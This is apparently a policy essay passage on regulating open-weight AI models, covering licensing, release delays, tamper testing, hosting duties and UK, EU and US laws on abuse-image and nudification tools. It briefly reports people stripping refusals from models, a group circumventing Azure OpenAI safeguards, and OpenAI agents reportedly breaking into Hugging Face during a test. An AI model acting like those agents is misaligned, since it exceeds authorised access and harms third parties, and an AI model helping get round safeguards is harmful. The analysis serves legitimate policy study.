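A licence would require a developer to get permission before publishing the weights of a model above some level of danger. Regulators could measure that level by computing power, which is simple, or by tests of what the model can do, which measure danger more directly. The GLM-5.3 calculation is a good argument for tests, because a model can be among the most dangerous of its time and still fall near or below a threshold set in computing operations.

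Opponents of an American licence object most strongly that other countries would keep publishing. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. All four are Chinese, so an American licence would not bind their developers. An article in Just Security raises the same concern as Saxe, that universities, start-ups and governments would turn to Chinese models, and expresses doubt that shutting down American ones would slow China.

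Supporters can reply that requiring a licence for only the few most dangerous models would still let American developers publish weaker ones, which are good enough for most of the people Just Security discusses. China's draft also suggests that Beijing accepts, in principle, restricting some AI technology because of what it can do. If both governments set similar limits for biology or hacking, neither country's developers would lose much to the other's. Without such an agreement, an American licence would mostly delay American models and do nothing about equally capable Chinese ones.

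A further problem with export controls as a form of licensing is that a developer can't publish weights for everyone and also keep them from foreigners. Another article in Just Security warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging models one by one instead. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not after publication, so controls on weights would have to apply before the upload.

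A licence requirement could also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might treat weights differently because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, but developers would certainly challenge the requirement.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. It calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but argues that the industry letter went too far the other way. It says open-weight developers, like closed ones, should take steps to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The principle is attractive but, like Amodei's mandatory tests, it would sometimes require developers not to publish a model's weights.

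### Delays and early access

A delay gives defenders time to use a model before attackers can, as Z.ai tried to do for two weeks with GLM-5.3. How much it helps depends on how fast people install fixes. If h is the number of days in which the owners of vulnerable machines fix half of those that remain, then after t days

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If h were 30 days (an invented value), 72% of the machines would still be vulnerable after two weeks and 12.5% after 90 days. This assumes that the fix exists on the first day, which is optimistic. A two-week delay is therefore mainly useful to the partners and to companies that can push out updates automatically.

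Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe another benefit of releasing a model in stages. A developer that first offers the model only through its own service can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans before releasing the weights. Evidence that criminals were using the hosted version successfully, which laboratory tests could not provide, would give the developer a reason to delay the release.

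A developer that delays releasing its weights can lose customers to a rival that publishes at once, and the delay protects nobody if the rival's model is just as capable. A legal minimum delay would remove that disadvantage among developers in the same country, but not between countries. Partners chosen for early access also gain a commercial advantage, and they are unlikely to include small organisations, which have the weakest defences. Regulators could reduce that problem by reserving some early-access places for public security agencies and the maintainers of free software, whose fixes reach people who never see the model. The length of the delay should also depend on how many fixes have reached users, because a preset date may pass before most of them are installed.

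### Tests for tampering

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible. Lawmakers could require this kind of test. The computing would cost little compared with the original training. Retraining GLM-5.3 on 300 million tokens, about the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, would take roughly 7 × 10^19 operations. That is less than a thousandth of one percent of a training run of 10^25 operations, so even a thousand attempts would add less than 1%. The larger expense is finding biologists and hackers who can design a realistic attack and judge the results.

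Such tests would stop a release only if a bad result had consequences. Otherwise, a developer could publish an alarming report and release the weights anyway. Among current laws, the European duties for systemic risk come closest to attaching such consequences, because a provider must reduce the risks it finds and the Commission can intervene.

A test can give false comfort, since attackers will have better tools in a year and released weights can't be recalled. Regulators could require a safety margin, so that a model would have to stay well below the dangerous level even after the strongest attack testers could devise. Any choice of width would be a guess, and a wide margin would block some harmless releases. But the Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 was far too low because of three settings in the test software, which is a reason to make the margin wide and to have more than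 one team do the testing.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an essay from Truth on the Market, argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't work and focus more on companies that provide access to models. Among these companies, Hugging Face mostly distributes model files, while OpenRouter handles users' requests and could check them for abuse. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who is paying but may not know which model the customer runs, and customers pay partly for that privacy.

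Sensible duties would differ in the same way. Rules could require hosting sites to act on reports and remove known copies of models that their makers advertise for crime. Companies that run models could be required to look for obvious abuse and share what they find, which might have caught some of the ARTEX users who relied on hosted models. Companies that rent out chips could be required to check the identity of anyone who rents enough to run the largest models, which would be less intrusive than inspecting their work.

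The record of takedowns supports the objection that criminals can simply move when they use small models, which anyone can remake and run at home. The objection is weaker for the largest models, which need eight or more H200 chips. That much hardware is hard to hide, and a gang that can't rent it under a false name has to buy it, steal access or use a foreign supplier. Each of these takes time and leaves traces. The checks would also affect researchers and small businesses, so the threshold would have to rise as chips improve, or it would soon cover ordinary computers.

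Lawfare mentions a cruder suggestion from some people in Washington, which is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would give Hugging Face a reason to delete the official versions of Qwen and GLM, which defenders use, while uncensored copies of American and French models stayed up. Liability based on a model's country of origin is a tool of trade policy, and any reduction in misuse would be incidental.

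### Watching what happens after release

Casper and colleagues want better ways to trace where released models go and how people use them. A public body could keep a register of capable open-weight models, with fingerprints of the official files, independent test results, and the date someone first published a copy with refusals removed. 10a Labs and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* have already shown that outsiders can count altered models on public sites, so the register need not cost much. It would also follow the NTIA's 2024 advice to collect evidence before deciding on restrictions.

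A register can't capture private use, where the worst misuse may take place, and can't stop the misuse it reveals. But regulators need this information to apply the other proposals. They can't set a sensible delay without knowing how fast uncensored copies appear, or judge a duty on hosting sites without knowing whether downloads fell or just moved to another site. Monitoring could do harm if it grew into a record of what individuals download, so the register should track only models, not their users.

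### Spending on defence, and on safer open models

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. In response, Uren argued that governments should spend on cyber defence and prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Uren wants them to put more effort into securing government and private systems than into mandatory guardrails and export bans.

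This is the best-supported proposal for dealing with hacking, because it doesn't depend on China's cooperation, on knowing which model an attacker used or on catching every copy. The NCSC's finding that basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw this autumn also supports it. It offers less to people harmed in other ways, since better passwords won't protect a schoolgirl from a fake nude or a lonely teenager from an encouraging chatbot.

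Biological attacks are harder to defend against, but companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines faster. These measures also help against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if the AI threat turns out to be small. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, treat such preparation as a complement to technical safeguards and new standards. That seems right for any threat where the defence takes years and an attack could take weeks.

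Releasing model weights also raises a question of fairness, because hospitals, schools and taxpayers may have to pay for more security after each release while the developer gets the benefit of publishing. A levy on the largest developers, open and closed, could shift some of that cost to them, although it would be hard to collect from a Chinese company that gives its model away.

Hedlin proposes that the United States also fund safer open-weight models as a national priority. This wouldn't bind anyone. Anyone who wants an uncensored model could still remove the safeguards from an American one, and the existing Chinese models would remain available. But most people who download a model never alter it, and they would get one with safer defaults. Public money could also pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as a large independent test of filtered training data, which nobody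 has yet reported. If a model trained on filtered data were as useful as its competitors for ordinary work, developers elsewhere could copy the method.

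## Laws against harmful tools and uses

The rules on releasing weights rarely apply to hobbyists who remove refusals from models. Governments can also punish people who build tools for a particular crime, or who commit that crime with any tool, without restricting general-purpose models. In 2026 Britain and the EU adopted laws against AI tools that make abusive sexual images, and American platforms became legally required to remove such images within 48 hours of a request.

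The new laws mainly cover images. Someone who sells a chatbot for writing ransomware or scam emails faces more legal risk from older hacking and fraud laws, which apply whatever the software is.

### Britain's offence for child abuse image tools

British law already banned making or keeping sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but not owning a model built to make them. Offenders were selling such models to one another at a significant profit, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

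The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap. Under section 72, which covers England and Wales, it is an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating such images or making them easier to create. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply the thing, which can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Scotland and Northern Ireland get matching offences with the same maximum.

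Ministers decide when most of the Act takes effect, and they had not yet brought this offence into force in late August 2026.

People accused of having or supplying such a tool have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Hosting sites aren't liable for a file that a user uploads if they didn't know what it was and remove it promptly on finding out. A site such as Hugging Face could therefore lose this protection if it received a complaint and left the file up. The offence also covers British people and companies acting abroad, but a foreigner who builds a model in another country is much harder to prosecute.

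### Permission to test

Testers who check whether a model will produce illegal images may commit a crime if it does. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create a defence for people they authorise to do such tests. That power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers cannot use the defence until ministers have made the regulations and given them permission. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. The defence can also cover tests for other illegal material, such as extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults.

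According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The foundation had no legal authority to test the companion chatbots it found on a website with illegal images, a problem this kind of authorisation could solve. Testers could also examine an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation, which is difficult with a closed one.

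The provision allows testing but doesn't require developers to submit models. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, some campaigners said more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

### Nudification tools in Britain and the EU

Britain has had a separate offence for nudification tools since 29 June 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. A tool is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use, so a disclaimer alone doesn't protect a seller. The maximum sentence is three years. The Home Office published guidance for police in October.

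Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence. However, creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

People charged with making or supplying a nudification tool have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. This is much harder for someone who publishes weights than for a company that runs an image editor. Courts will have to decide whether that difficulty excuses the publisher or means the weights should have stayed private.

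The EU's bans, an amendment to the AI Act, cover sexual images of real people made without consent and child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The deal that legislators reached in May, described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), bars companies from putting an AI system on the European market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. It also applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use a system. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's outright bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

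The ban on systems without reasonable safety measures doesn't depend on the developer's purpose, so it could apply to a general image service like Grok, whose developer never set out to make a nudification tool. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that editing an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts shown nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

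Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The ban is less complete for downloadable models. It applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models because a model needs further parts, such as an interface, before people can use it. A free web page for editing photographs is a system, but a file of model weights alone probably isn't. The Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned ones, so a company can't avoid the rule by releasing its editor as open source. But a hobbyist who shares a file outside any commercial activity may not be placing anything on the market, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

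### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime since May 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. The law does not cover the tools used to make the images. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In April 2026 a man in Ohio became the first person convicted under the law, after pleading guilty to charges that included publishing AI-made sexual images.

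The duties on platforms began on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that they apply broadly to websites, apps and online services that let users post their own material. A platform must give people a way to report an image, then remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost $53,088, so a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could in theory owe about $53 million. Britain's new Act also provides for a 48-hour removal duty.

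The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. It began by publishing guidance, opening a complaints website and sending warning letters to companies, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Breaches should be easy to prove. The law firm Reed Smith points out in *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* that one complaint is enough if it shows a valid request and an image still online.

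The Act doesn't define a harmful tool. Hugging Face would probably have to remove a fake nude that somebody posted there, but not the model that made it, because a file of weights isn't an intimate image. A victim could get the same picture taken down repeatedly while the model remained available to make new ones. The duty to remove "identical copies" is also weak because a user can generate a slightly different picture in seconds.

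### Whether an uncensored model counts as a harmful tool

Britain's offence against AI models for creating child abuse images probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who removes the refusals from a Qwen language model and uploads it as "unrestricted", because the hobbyist adapted the model to answer everything, not to create abuse images. In its factsheet, the UK government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. The Act itself is less reassuring, because it uses the words "made or adapted" and doesn't mention "optimise".

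These laws concern images, so in most cases they also don't cover a language model that only writes text. The British offence might cover a chatbot built to help offenders set up image models, since the offence includes making abuse images easier to create. Another section of the Act, also not in force in late August, extends the ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to advice on creating such images. That section could apply to an offender who saves a chatbot's instructions, even if the chatbot is legal.

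Laws against hacking tools long predate chatbots. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply a program intending that someone will use it for hacking, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to do so. The Fraud Act 2006 has similar offences for tools used in fraud. Guilt under these laws depends on what the person intended, knew or believed, so prosecutors can use an advertisement for the tool as evidence.

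| Law | What makes a tool unlawful | Does a general uncensored language model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| UK child abuse image offence | Someone made or adapted it to create abuse images, or to help create them | Probably not |
| UK nudification offence | A reasonable person would think it was for making fake intimate images | Not if it only writes text |
| EU bans | A system is sold for making such images, or lacks reasonable safety measures | Not if it only writes text |
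| US Take It Down Act | No test for tools | No |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | The maker or supplier intends it for hacking, or the supplier believes such use is likely | Possibly, if someone sells it to hackers |

The sellers of WormGPT and its successors would struggle to argue that they had legitimate customers in mind. The person who marketed a version of GLM-5.3 for offensive hacking has a better defense, because professional testers also attack systems, with permission. If the same person had published the same weights with a plain description, a prosecutor would have had much less evidence of a harmful purpose. Careful wording therefore helps a publisher under the law, as it does under Hugging Face's rules, although private messages to customers can reveal a purpose that the publisher kept off the public page.

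### What prosecutors and companies have done

In the clearest cases, courts punished people for what they did with AI, and prosecutors didn't need a special law about models. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, sentenced a man to 18 years in prison. He had used 3D design software with an AI feature to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, some for paying customers. His crimes also included encouraging others to rape children, so the sentence doesn't show how courts treat AI images alone. That month a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended sentence for creating malicious software with the help of chatbots.

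Civil lawsuits can reach suppliers whom the police haven't caught. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and later reported that ten of them had gone offline or could no longer be reached from California. The sites had to be easy to find because they needed visitors. Operators can open new sites under other names, but they have to attract an audience again each time.

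In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used customers' stolen API keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service, written software to get around the safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members then speculated online about who would be identified, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

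Two months later, Microsoft named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to the police. Bringing someone in Iran before an American court is difficult, but the seizure interrupted the business without any arrests.

Microsoft's case depended on the group's use of the company's computers. That use gave Microsoft logs to search, a website to seize, and a legal injury of its own. If the same people had made the same pictures with an open image model on their own machines, Microsoft would have had no reason to investigate and no grounds to sue. The celebrities could still have sued if they had found out who was responsible.

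### Suing mainstream companies

A company with a public name, staff and money is much easier to sue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No criminal user was involved, so OpenAI can't argue that someone else misused its product. No court has yet ruled on the allegations or decided what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

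The FTC is using older consumer protection powers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate investigation. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Subpoenas can reveal whether a company's public statements matched what its staff knew, though a subpoena isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

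Families have also had some success suing over chatbots as defective products. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI let most of her claims go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge wasn't prepared to accept at that stage that they were speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. If they follow it, providers will have a financial reason to fix dangerous behaviour even where no law on AI requires it.

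British regulation is moving in the same direction. The law firm Wiggin notes that the new Act also covers AI chatbots, amid concern that earlier rules did not cover some of them.

These cases put pressure on the services that most people use, and for self-harm that is probably where pressure does the most good. They also burden companies that keep records and employ people to investigate abuse, because the more incidents a company discovers, the more documents its opponents can find. If courts and regulators treat every incident as proof of negligence, companies may look for them less carefully.

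### Anonymous makers and private users

Most makers of uncensored models publish under invented names, but some can be traced. A hosting site may hold an email address or connection records, and a court can order it to hand them over. An investigator who finds the maker still has to show that the maker broke a law, which is harder than finding them if all they did was remove a model's refusals. A victim who sues would also have to prove that this particular copy caused the harm, even though thousands of similar ones were available.

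Private use leaves even less to find. If nobody complains and no image or message leaves the computer, police usually have no reason to look. Longer sentences don't help much with this, as a simple calculation shows:

average time in prison per offender = chance of conviction × length of sentence

If offenders had a hypothetical 2% chance of conviction, a five-year sentence would average about five weeks per offender. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would double this average, but criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

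The British Act lets border officers require someone entering or leaving the country to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that the person is carrying abuse images. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with a police database of known images. The UK government acknowledges in its factsheet that the scan finds only material already in the database. A newly generated image would not match. Police could add AI models known to generate abuse images to the database, but the scan would miss repackaged copies.

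In practice, the authorities mostly catch private users when they do something that affects other people, such as posting a picture, threatening the person in it, or hacking a company. By then the harm has often happened. Police can still examine a seized computer, and Britain's offence would let prosecutors charge its owner for a model built to make abuse images, even if the images had been deleted.

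### Objections to going further

A ban on possessing particular models would face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish people merely for having obscene material in their own homes. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that case to dismiss a possession charge against a man accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge allowed the charges of producing such images and sending them to a minor, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

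The usual reply is that abuse images aren't a private matter. The Supreme Court has allowed states to ban possession of images of real children because each copy continues the harm to the child. The same reasoning could extend to a model trained on photographs of a known victim, which can make new images of that child indefinitely. That argument is much weaker for a general model that has never been used this way.

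A broader ban on any model without refusals would also affect novelists, security testers and historians who want frank summaries of extremist propaganda. The law could exempt legitimate uses, but people who run such models on home computers would then have to prove a good purpose to the police. A narrower law would punish people who supply an altered model knowing that a particular customer wants it for a crime. Existing laws on assisting crime may already cover that, so a new law would add little.

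Fast takedowns raise another concern about speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the Take It Down Act lacks safeguards against requests made in bad faith. A platform that has 48 hours to decide, and faces a large fine for leaving up a picture it should have removed, has good reason to delete pictures without checking requests carefully. Someone could exploit that to remove lawful journalism or satire. Victims' supporters can answer that thousands of people may copy an image in two days, and that platforms can restore a wrongly deleted picture but can't make people forget a humiliating one. Both points are fair, but a penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick appeal would reduce the abuse without giving platforms more time.

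Detecting private misuse would require more intrusive measures, such as software on every computer that checks what a model produces. The case for this is strongest with child abuse images, which have no lawful use to protect. But a determined offender could turn the software off or use an older machine, and the software would also scan the files of a therapist who runs a model at home to keep patients' words private. Searching only the devices of people whom police already have reason to suspect finds fewer offenders, but it doesn't expose those patients' words.
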